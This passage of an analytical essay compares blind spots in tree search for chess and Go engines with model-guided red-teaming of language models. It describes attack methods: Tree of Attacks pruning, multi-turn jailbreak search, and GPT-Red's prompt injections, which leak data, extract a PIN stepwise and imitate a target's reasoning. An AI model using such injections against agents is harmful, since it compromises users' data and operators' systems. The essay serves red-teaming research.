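The gap depends on the value the search assumes for an untried move, a setting known as first-play urgency. According to Lc0, AlphaZero uses 0, the value of a draw on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the favourite averages 0.6, the gap is 0.6, and the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.0001 after nine million visits. But if every move tried so far averages −0.3, the 0 assumed for an untried move is higher, so the search soon tries that move even if its prior is zero.

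Leela Chess Zero values an untried move at the parent's average value minus an amount that depends on the total prior of the moves already tried. Once the favourite has most of the visits, the parent's average is close to the favourite's, so the untried move is valued below the favourite by roughly the amount subtracted, whether the position is won or lost. The developers reason that untried moves are probably worse because they have lower priors. That is sensible for choosing a chess move, but a red team looking for failures that the prior rates low can't rely on it.

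In red-teaming, the values are usually judge scores. If untried options count as 0 and every attempt so far has failed, tried and untried options have the same value. PUCT then spreads its visits in proportion to the prior, and an option with prior P gets its first visit after about 1/P visits to the parent. Once the search finds an easy fault, the option that led to it has a higher value than the untried ones.

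On the toy target, tree search can be far slower than sampling from the prior. Suppose the search picks a language, then a format, then a topic, with c = 2. English prompts trigger an easy fault a fifth of the time, while prompts in the needed language score 0 unless the format and topic are also right. Until the search finds that combination, all scores within the needed language are equal, so visits there follow the prior, and it takes about 10,000 of them to reach the right format and topic. The language has a prior of 1/1000 and a gap of 0.2, so it gets about 0.01 × √N visits. For that to reach 10,000, N must be about a trillion. Sampling from the prior would take ten million draws on average.

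### When early rewards mislead

PUCT can also fail when no single step has a low prior. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduced an example now known as the D-chain, in which the search faces up to D choices in a row between stopping and continuing. With D = 20, stopping at the first choice gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all twenty times gives a reward of 1. Until the search has done so, every result it gets from continuing is worse than stopping at the first choice.

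Coquelin and Munos note that UCT visits every node infinitely often, so it eventually finds the best reward. But this can take an extraordinarily long time, because the average value of a branch reflects the poor choices the search has made inside it so far. The UCB bonus accounts for random noise in the rewards but not for this bias.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to PUCT. They give both options a prior of 1/2 at every step and write c for the PUCT constant times 1/2. Let m_d be the number of passes that have gone on at least d times when the search is about to reach the reward of 1 for the first time. At every step, going on has a lower average than stopping, by at least 1/D. Its bonus must cover that difference:

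c √m_(d−1) / (m_d + 1) ≥ 1/D

and therefore

m_(d−1) ≥ (m_d / (cD))²

Each step back towards the root thus squares the number of passes required, apart from the division by cD. Near the end of the chain the numbers are too small for squaring to matter, but they at least double with each step back. Once they are large enough, the squares compound, and the total number of passes T satisfies

T ≥ 2^(2^k), where k = D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down

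For D = 20 and c = 2, log₂ 40 is about 5.32, so k is 8 and the search needs at least 2²⁵⁶ passes, or about 10⁷⁷. The paper gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ for this example, which would follow from natural logarithms, but its formula uses base-2 logarithms. Neither number of passes is feasible. A breadth-first search, which tries all sequences level by level, needs only about 2²⁰ steps, or a million. Random draws from the same prior would also need about a million on average, so in this case the search does far worse using the scores than it would ignoring them.

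Because the D-chain is deterministic, a search could avoid visiting any finished sequence twice, and Orseau and Munos point out that the bound would not apply to such a search. It would use up the twenty ways of stopping and reach the reward by its twenty-first pass. To rule this out, they suggest an infinite tree in which no sequence ever finishes. Conversations with a chatbot are closer to the infinite tree, since an attacker model can nearly always write another variant of a message that has already scored well.

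The D-chain is also a worst case. Ramanujan and colleagues note that such results don't explain why UCT does well in Go, and they tested milder traps in two-player game trees 20 levels deep, where the losing side of the tree looked better on average. When the searching player had a simple winning strategy and the opponent's reply was deeply hidden, UCT settled on the win after about 560 passes if its first samples favored the winning side and after about 3,800 if they didn't. When both strategies were deep, the figures were about 30,000 and 33,000. Misleading early samples slowed the search by up to a factor of eight, far less than in the D-chain.

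Part of the delay came from averaging. If a node has averaged 0.2 over 1,000 visits, it needs about 1,670 more visits that all return a perfect 1 before its average reaches 0.7. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that another way of backing up values might work better, but they found that the obvious alternative, backing up the best result instead of the average, tends to be brittle. It also wouldn't help on the D-chain, because until the search reaches the end, the best result from continuing is still worse than stopping.

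Coquelin and Munos propose a safer rule with much larger bonuses near the root. Its worst-case loss grows exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially. However, it samples the branches at the root almost evenly for a time exponential in the depth, even when one branch is obviously bad.

### Trees of attacks

Tree-search methods for red-teaming differ in how they treat low-scoring branches. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which starts from a harmful request that the target should refuse. In each round, an attacker model writes four variations of every prompt kept so far. An evaluator model deletes the variations that have drifted off topic, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. The search stops if an answer scores 10. Otherwise, it keeps the ten highest-scoring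 prompts, deletes the others and begins another round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) classifies this as beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidates at each level. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) notes that beam search cannot reconsider a node after pruning it. In a full round of 40 variations, the search prunes at least 30. An attack that needs two more rewrites to succeed may well be among them, and a larger budget for later rounds won't recover it. PUCT would also rate the same prompt low and might not return to it for a million visits, but its bonus for that prompt would keep growing.

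Pruning helped against the models of the time. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic filter, it succeeded on 72%, with 55.4 queries. With one variation per prompt instead of four, it succeeded on 48%, with 33.1 queries. But the version without the filter still kept only ten prompts per round, and Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that off-topic prompts sometimes took all ten places. The comparison therefore doesn't show where the deleted branches would have led.

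Some systems mix the two approaches. *AMT-X* (2026) treats attack techniques as bandit arms and picks among them with a UCB rule, which would normally keep returning to neglected ones. But after the opening phases of a conversation, it blacklists any technique that scores near zero and misses the goal of its phase for the rest of that conversation. This saves turns if the target would always reject the technique, but it misses attacks that would have worked later.

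*LLaVAShield* (2025) attacks models that accept images, using a search with a PUCT formula in which P is the judge's score for the conversation so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, rather than the attacker model's own probability. A message with a poor first score therefore gets both a low value and a small bonus. If the paper rescales this score as it does rewards, the lowest score makes P zero, so the message gets no bonus however long the search runs. The value term mixes the average with the best score seen further down the branch, which reduces the averaging problem once the search finds a high score there.

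*MIRROR* (2026) applies PUCT to a list of ways to alter an attack. Its prior favours alterations that worked in similar past attacks but gives every alteration a small positive probability, and the search can also mix in a uniform distribution. For example, with 20 alterations and a 10% uniform share, none would have a prior below 0.005. At a gap of 0.2 and c = 2, the least favoured alteration would first be tried after about 400 visits, which is feasible for a red team.

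Such a floor, like the UCB rule's opening round, needs a ready-made list of options. In Go, the rules supply that list and the prior only ranks the moves. In most attack trees, the attacker model writes the branches, so its prior influences which options exist before the selection formula chooses among them. *LLaVAShield* caps the number of branches per node, and the search can't reach a message that the attacker model didn't write as one of them. The same limit applies to plain UCT, which Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use in *MUSE* to choose among conversational moves such as approaching a topic through related concepts or taking on a professional role. They chose tree search partly because the biases of language models tend to confine attacks to similar paths. The search found more successful attacks than earlier multi-turn methods, with an average success rate of 37.8% on one benchmark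 against 20.9% for the next best method. But the attacker model still writes every message, so UCT can only choose among the messages that model produces.

OpenAI's GPT-Red leaves the search procedure to the attacker model. Within a single test, the model can branch over variants of a message and try each one on the target. For the same number of queries, attackers that could branch this way succeeded more often than those that took the best of several independent attempts. However, no fixed formula guarantees that a branching attacker will return to a variant it has dropped.

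## What game engines overlooked, and why

A forced win in chess or Go exists whether or not an engine finds it, so researchers can check whether a search missed one. Red teams can seldom do this, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's faults. Researchers have also published the priors and visit counts for several wins that engines missed, so it is possible to examine how much a low prior contributed to those misses.

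### Plaskett's puzzle

The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen devised this chess study in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a Brussels tournament in 1987, and only Mikhail Tal solved it. In a corrected version, White can force checkmate in fifteen moves. White starts with two knight checks, then gives check with a bishop and lets the black king capture the knight. White is behind in material at that point, so the sacrifice looks like a blunder to anyone who has not seen the mate.

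Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to two engines. Leela Chess Zero, which uses PUCT to choose which moves to explore, gave the winning first move a prior of 7.4% and a different knight move a prior of 15.8%. After 60 million nodes it had not found the mate. About 92.5% of those nodes followed the other knight move and 7.4% followed the winning one. When the researchers played the winning first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million nodes.

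The low prior was only part of the problem. The winning move had already received 4.4 million of the 60 million nodes searched (7.4%), four-fifths of the 5.5 million Leela later needed. At the same share, it would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million nodes in total. If its visits grew only with the square root of the total, as PUCT implies for a move rated below the favourite, it would have taken about 92 million. By this rough estimate, the search needed 13 to 17 times as many nodes because it had to find the first move.

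The remaining difficulty was deeper in the search tree. In the line Leela expected after the correct first move, White's second move was also correct, but on the third White promoted a pawn instead of sacrificing the knight. Maharaj and colleagues explain that the engine has to find the entire checkmating sequence before it rates the sacrifice as worthwhile.

The other engine, Stockfish 14, searches moves to a set depth, skipping lines that a better alternative already rules out, and then repeats the search one step deeper. It has no policy network to divide up its visits, but it sorts the moves and searches those near the end of the list less deeply. Maharaj and colleagues think the sacrifice was near the end because other moves leave White with more material. In the original version of the puzzle, the winning first move was not among Stockfish's top five at a depth of 30 half-moves (a half-move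 is one player's turn). In the corrected version, Stockfish found the mate at a stated depth of 37, although the mate is only 30 half-moves long.

The low ranking thus delayed Stockfish but didn't stop it from finding the move. Each increase in the stated depth also deepens the search of low-ranked moves, and Stockfish stops applying some of its pruning rules beyond a certain depth. The search still took a great deal of computation, covering nearly 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes. Leela evaluates positions much more slowly, but hardware doesn't explain its failure. Maharaj and colleagues gave it 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, by a conversion based on a 2021 engine tournament.

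Stockfish lost its advantage once the first move had been played. It then needed about 500 million nodes to find the mate, roughly 90 times as many as Leela. A selective search like Leela's can be very efficient once it is started on the right branch.

### Similar priors, opposite results

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) reports two other Leela positions in which the winning first moves had almost the same prior. In one, White can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen, but the policy network gave the sacrifice 15.96% and a knight move 60.69%. In the other, from a game against Stockfish 12, White can force mate in five, starting with a quiet rook move. That move had the second-highest prior, 16.5%, behind a rook check at 35.9%.

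| Position | Prior of the winning first move | Prior of the favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in two | 15.96% | 60.69% | Found after 15 nodes |
| Mate in five | 16.5% | 35.9% | Missed after more than a million nodes |
| Plaskett's puzzle | 7.4% | 15.8% | Missed after 60 million nodes |

Leela solved one of Zhou and Riis's positions at once and missed the other. The first move's prior can't explain this, but the value estimates differed much more between the two positions. In the mate in two, the value network gave White a 79.4% chance of winning after the queen sacrifice and 36.2% after the favourite move, so a single visit made the sacrifice look better. In the mate in five, the estimates were 63.5% for the winning move and 64.5% for the favourite, so a visit didn't make the winning move look better, and the mate was nine half-moves away. Zhou and Riis give priors only for the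 first move, so a low prior later in the line may also have contributed. They note that a conventional engine would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

In a third position, a pawn ending that Zhou and Riis built, the policy network gave 50.4% to a losing move and 20.7% to the winning one. The search corrected the mistake within a few nodes because the value network rated the winning move at 90.3% and the losing one at 18.4%.

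The policy and value networks may both be unhelpful when the answer depends on every part of the position at once. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple calculation with the heap sizes shows who is winning, but it depends on whether certain sums are odd or even, so hiding a small part of the board can make it impossible to tell who is ahead. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. On larger boards, its policy network often gave the search no useful guidance and its value network did no better than guessing. The toy target from the first section is similar, because its judge gives no credit for a partly correct prompt.

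### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Two moves became famous as one-in-ten-thousand moves. AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game, which it won. Lee played move 78 in the fourth, the only game he won.

The figures for moves 37 and 78 describe how likely a human was to play each move, not how likely AlphaGo was to choose it after searching. The AlphaGo team wrote in a post, reprinted by History of Information, that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning* describes the figure for move 78 as the share of people who would have tried it.

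The estimated probability for move 37 may still have been close to the prior in AlphaGo's search. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, and Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) explains that the policy network narrowed the search to the moves most likely to lead to a win. If the estimate came from a network trained to predict human moves, and the search used that network, the search chose a move with a prior of about 0.0001.

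Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability. A high estimate explains why the search kept returning to the move, but not why it first tried it, because a search has to visit a move before it can estimate its value. The first visit had to come from the exploration bonus or a favourable assumption about untried moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) presents move 37 as an example of what is possible when a method rewards high returns even without human precedent. But an engine does not necessarily rate a move as improbable just because people rarely play it, particularly if the engine has trained on its own games.

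To prepare for move 78, AlphaGo had to anticipate an unlikely reply by its opponent, Lee Sedol. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that the move threw the program off and that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, said its mistake came at move 79. In tweets reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, Hassabis added that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. A low prior could explain why AlphaGo had not prepared for move 78. It can't by itself explain why the program's estimate of its winning chances was still high after Lee played the move, although low priors on Lee's next moves may have kept the search from correcting that estimate.

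### An attacker trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required permission to run the network on any position but not access to its weights. Wang and colleagues started the adversary with random weights, partly to encourage exploration. An untrained program would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so they first matched it against an early, weaker version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version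 or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule to KataGo that blocked such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They ran the training again and got a different attack.

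In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Wang and colleagues think even someone who has played for a few months might find the moves that save the ring. The adversary also loses to amateurs.

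This attack won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. Against the ordinary version, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures are based on 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where it had its last chance to save a game. It played a losing move every time.

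A low prior on the saving move is unlikely to explain those five errors. By the PUCT calculation in the previous section, with a gap of 0.2 and a constant of 2, a search with a billion visits tries every move with a prior above about three in a million at least once. KataGo's settings may differ, but it had probably tried the saving moves and failed to rate them as better. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture. If nearly every move is rated as winning, a move that saves the ring does not score noticeably higher than the others.

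David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested why it misjudges groups that form a ring in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu thinks the network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can circulate and include the same liberties repeatedly, so a group in danger looks safe. Wu estimated that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for training to favour a more complicated method. Editing such a position to break the ring consistently removes the misjudgement. Wu was over 70% confident in this general account.

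More search made KataGo harder to beat. Wang and colleagues examined ten decisive positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. KataGo chose wrongly in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a correct move in eight with 500,000. The adversary adapted when it trained against opponents that searched more. In a sample of games, the average delay between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger.

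### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and the adversary started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on later networks, which had received at least twice as much of this training:

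| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The 2024 figures show that KataGo still had the weakness after nearly a year and a half of repairs. Although these figures are higher, they don't show that KataGo had become weaker, because researchers trained a separate adversary for each row.

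Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences. In the first, they alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. With a little search, each defender soon beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. Yet the last attacker, trained against the final defender, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of network was responsible by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. An adversary given further training beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Wu's liberty-counting explanation concerns networks that pass information between neighbouring points, so it can't fully explain the failure. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against an equal that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration.

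The attackers lacked variety too. Almost every reliable attack was some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues produced an exception by restarting training from an early adversary that had not yet learned to make rings. It learned to induce KataGo to give away two stones in a way that brought a dead group back to life. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more. When they trained from the same starting point against the final defender from the nine rounds, the resulting adversary made rings.

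*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later defence, which alternates transformer layers with KataGo-style ones. This reduced the probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had provided, which is a test against known attacks. KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against known attacks before somebody trained a new adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence that strong Go programs can fail badly.

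### Three causes

A low prior makes a search slow to try an option and to return to it. Making the move for the engine and letting it search from there can show whether the low prior contributed to a miss. Leela solved Plaskett's puzzle once the first move was made for it, so that move's low prior helped cause the failure. More computation or a more even prior should help in such cases.

A wrong value estimate misleads the search after it has reached the option. This best describes KataGo's errors at a billion visits. Extra visits may only repeat the same misjudgement until the search goes deep enough to reach the capture. Wrong values and low priors are not fully separate problems, since KataGo's policy and value estimates come from one network, and Wu reports that training on rings changed both. KataGo may also have given low priors to the opponent's moves that would complete the capture.

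When a payoff comes late, the search has little guidance until it reaches the end of a line. The sacrifice in Plaskett's puzzle is the clearest case, and the mate in five may be another. The D-chain in the previous section isolates this cause, since both options have a prior of one half at every step and every reward is accurate. In practice, a late payoff and a wrong value often occur together. Almost no one could judge Plaskett's sacrifice without working out the mate, whereas an amateur can see that KataGo's ring is in danger, so a better value network would be a more realistic remedy for the ring than for the sacrifice. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the three defences, suggests that the attack with the two stones also works by delaying the collapse until the network no longer predicts it.

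### What carries over to red-teaming

Low priors can make model-guided red-teaming miss failures, just as they can make chess engines miss moves. They can do more harm in red-teaming because most attack trees contain only what the attacker model writes.

Wrong value estimates matter wherever a red team scores unfinished or partly successful attacks. Wang and colleagues rewarded their adversary based on the results of finished games, which follow from the rules of Go. If they had used KataGo's own estimate of who was winning, a nearly complete ring would have received almost no reward, because that estimate still favored KataGo. Red-teaming often has no such rules, and its judge may be a language model. If that model shares the target's misunderstanding, it may pass answers that it should flag.

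Late payoffs also occur in long conversations and in tests of AI agents, where an early step may look useless until a later one succeeds. They matter less for single-message attacks, because the target answers immediately.

Red-teaming is easier than chess in one respect. A forced mate has to work against every possible defence, so the engine must check them all. A red team needs only one input that makes the target fail, and the target doesn't normally compute countermoves several moves ahead. Many different prompts may also trigger the same fault, whereas a chess puzzle has one intended solution.

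Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. Engine training mainly produces champions, which can steer the game towards positions they know, and that is enough to win tournaments. An attacker model that only needs a high success rate can likewise rely on a few familiar attacks, but a red team looking for unknown failures needs an attacker closer to an expert.

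KataGo's self-play resembles the setup that Perez and colleagues used, in which the same model was both attacker and target. The ring weakness remained after more than 15,000 GPU-days of self-play. The adversary, which started from random weights and was rewarded specifically for beating KataGo, found the weakness with about 14% as much computation. So a guided search can find a failure that the target's own search almost never encounters, provided that the guided search has a different starting point and learns from a reliable result.

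However, the conditions were unusually favourable to the adversary. It could query KataGo's network freely, and KataGo did not change during the adversary's training. For a large language model, 14% of the training computation would be an enormous budget for a red team. The adversary also won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained on. The idea behind the attack transferred much better. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned to make the rings without computer help, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server.

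## Reaching an improbable attack through likelier steps

The adversary that beat KataGo first trained against an early, weak version of it and moved on to stronger versions as it won. A win against the final version was too improbable at the start, but training against each version made a win against the next one likely enough.

An attacker model might reach an improbable prompt through a series of likelier steps. This is the strongest reason to think that a guided search can find failures its prior rates as nearly impossible. It works only if there is a way to measure whether the search is getting closer.

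### Adding costs instead of multiplying them

For the toy target, a judge that reports which features are right cuts the average number of draws from ten million to at most 1,000 + 100 + 100 = 1,200, because the draws needed for the three features add up instead of multiplying. The actual average is lower, about 1,016, because each draw tests all the missing features at once.

The saving depends on how much the judge reports:

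| What the judge reports | Average draws needed |
|---|---|
| Complete success only | 10 million |
| Nothing until the language and format are both right | 100,100 |
| How many features are right | about 3,000 at most |
| Which features are right | about 1,000 |

A search guided only by a count can change one feature at a time and undo any change that lowers it. In the second row, one big step accounts for nearly all the draws, and extra help with the topic would save at most 100.

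The general method is multilevel splitting, which Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described in 1951 for simulating particles that pass through thick shielding. Few simulated particles get all the way through. The simulation therefore keeps those that reach a certain depth, makes copies of them and continues from there. For a search, let A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ be a series of levels, each contained in the one before, with the failure itself as the last. Then

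P(failure) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₘ | Aₘ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any nested levels. The search saves draws by working through the factors one at a time. If the failure has probability p and the m levels are equally hard, each factor is p^(1/m), and the search needs about m / p^(1/m) draws instead of 1/p. For a failure with probability one in ten million, it needs about 6,300 draws with two levels, about 650 with three and 70 with seven.

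These figures assume that the search can see when an attempt reaches a level. They also assume that it can keep whatever got the attempt there while varying the rest. (Statisticians use splitting to estimate how rare an event is, but a red team can use it simply to find one.)

### Token-level coverage

A language model already writes in small steps, one token at a time. Besides the coverage coefficient for whole responses, Foster and colleagues define one for single steps:

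C_token = largest value of π\*(next token | text so far) / π_base(next token | text so far)

Suppose a successful attack has twenty tokens and the base model gives each a probability of one half. If the best policy always writes this attack, it doubles the probability of each token, so the token-level coefficient is 2. The coefficient for the whole text is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Their Theorem 5.1 gives an algorithm whose sample count is polynomial in the token-level coefficient and whose number of reward queries doesn't depend on either coefficient. The algorithm works backwards, learning to choose the last token, then the one before it, and so on. For each position, it builds a small set of informative beginnings to continue from.

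The judge in this setting still scores only complete responses. What replaces partial credit is a pair of assumptions:

- At every step, the best policy has the same feature-based form that their lower bound assumed for whole responses. This doesn't follow even if the reward is itself a weighted sum of features of each step.
- The algorithm can return to any earlier beginning and continue from it.

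The first assumption is the demanding one, because the features of an unfinished text must indicate how promising it is. If only one text in a million works and nothing in its first half distinguishes it from the others, a description that could fit any candidate would need roughly a million features. The bound grows with the number of features, so it would be useless in that case. Foster and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept, and its other requirements are much higher than those of their algorithm for whole responses.

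A step can be longer than a token. It could be a lemma in a proof or, in red-teaming, one message in a conversation. A tester can often return to an earlier point by resending the conversation up to there, but usually can't if a live system has already placed an order or deleted a file.

### Partial credit from a standing start

Partial credit can help even when the starting model has no visible successes. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. On one family of puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved nothing in 128 attempts. Training it with a reward only for programs that passed every test produced no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100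 updates, with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01%.

Training worked when the researchers used the two rewards in sequence, starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved less than 1% of puzzles for about 450 updates, then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 complete solutions in that period for the training to build on.

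It isn't clear how improbable a solution was at the start. For any one puzzle, 128 misses rule out only success rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. All-or-nothing training failed even with 768 attempts per update, which suggests that the true rate was much lower. On a harder family of puzzles, the recipe slightly increased the share of tests passed but produced no complete solutions.

*T1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, describes the same problem in a more practical setting. At first, the agents completed tasks too rarely to learn from their successes, and an all-or-nothing reward gave them no credit for partial success. The developers switched to rewarding agents according to the number of checks they passed. They could do this because they had built their tasks with many separate checks, unlike those in another collection they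 examined.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, applies stepwise search to red-teaming on a very large scale. Its main task is to find prompt injections, instructions that an outsider slips into a model's input, such as an email or web page that an AI agent reads. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much computation as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

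The training is a form of self-play, in which the attacker model and several targets learn at the same time. One round goes as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, a target, a goal such as leaking private data, and one place where the attacker model may insert text.
2. The attacker model tries out drafts on the target, reads the results and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
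4. The target continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker model earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Partial progress can guide the attacker model within a single test. After each draft, the attacker has access to what the target did, feedback from judge models, and often the target's token probabilities. Even when the target refuses, these probabilities may show that it came closer to complying than before.

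In one test, the attacker model had to extract a secret four-digit PIN. It learned to use n-ary search, which divides the remaining possibilities into n groups and finds out which group contains the PIN. With ten groups each time, four replies from the target are enough, whereas guessing one PIN at a time takes about 5,000 guesses on average. This works only if the target leaks a little information with each reply.

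OpenAI found that drafting attacks in sequence beat making the same number of independent attempts (best-of-N sampling), and by a wider margin as the number of queries grew. OpenAI had not trained the attacker model for this task, and the model's weights never changed, so the improvement came from what it learned during the test. An attack that is unlikely as a first draft can therefore become likelier after a few replies, though the experiment doesn't show how unlikely any of the successful attacks were at first.

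The attacks also became more complex over the course of training. An early attack might simply tell the target to ignore its previous instructions. Later attacks included text that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. OpenAI's researchers had not seen this attack before, although another group found it at about the same time.

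The improving targets served much like the KataGo adversary's series of opponents. In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist a strategy, and recovered as the attacker found another. An improving target helps because easy attacks stop earning rewards, which splitting alone does not achieve. In the toy example, this would be like repairing the fault that many English prompts trigger, so that training no longer favoured English.

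Self-play against a single target often made the attacker model converge on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI reduced this by using many targets, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack. In one test, it trained an attacker model against nine fixed targets and tried the attacks found for each target on the other eight. These attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each target's own weaknesses. The test doesn't measure how many kinds of attack the attacker missed on all nine.

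### What the comparisons with people and GPT-5.5 show

In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red beat human red-teamers by 84% to 13%. Both attacked GPT-5.1, in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better once it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. So part of GPT-Red's advantage over the humans comes from querying the target, and part from training.

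The paper cautions that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, since humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. This is a serious limitation because each test scenario fixes the attack's goal and where it is inserted, so the test can't reveal failures that require a different goal or entry point. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every attack in the human set; the one apparent success was a grading error. This is evidence that training against GPT-Red protects against attacks people had already written, but not evidence that it protects against attacks nobody has thought of.

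A second comparison is more directly relevant to the prior because it tests GPT-Red against GPT-5.5, the model it started from. OpenAI gave both models ten tasks that neither had trained on, in which they had to make a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. The attackers could choose which task to try next and use what they had learned on earlier ones. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

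OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on its office vending machine, which an AI agent ran. GPT-Red could make mistakes and try again in a simulation. It then used its attack on the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

### Were the attacks improbable to begin with?

None of this shows that GPT-Red found an attack to which GPT-5.5 gave a very low probability. OpenAI doesn't report the probability of any attack under the starting model. A complex attack may emerge late because it was improbable, or because simpler attacks earned enough reward until the targets learned to resist them. GPT-5.5's stall on the hard tasks is better evidence, but it comes from three runs on ten tasks. Those runs could easily miss an attack that GPT-5.5 writes once in a thousand attempts, and such an attack would still be ten thousand times more likely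 than the toy failure.

The missing measurement is how likely GPT-5.5 is, given the same instructions as GPT-Red, to produce any attack of a certain class, such as those that imitate the target's reasoning. The probability of one exact text would reveal little, because almost every long text is improbable. OpenAI could estimate the probability of the class by drawing many attacks from GPT-5.5 and counting how many belong to it. If none of 30 million did, the probability would be below about one in ten million, at 95% confidence.

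For rare classes, it would take less compute to start from GPT-Red's successful attacks and weight each by how much less likely GPT-5.5 is to write it than GPT-Red is. Both models reason before they write, so the calculation would have to account for the many different trains of thought that can lead to the same attack.

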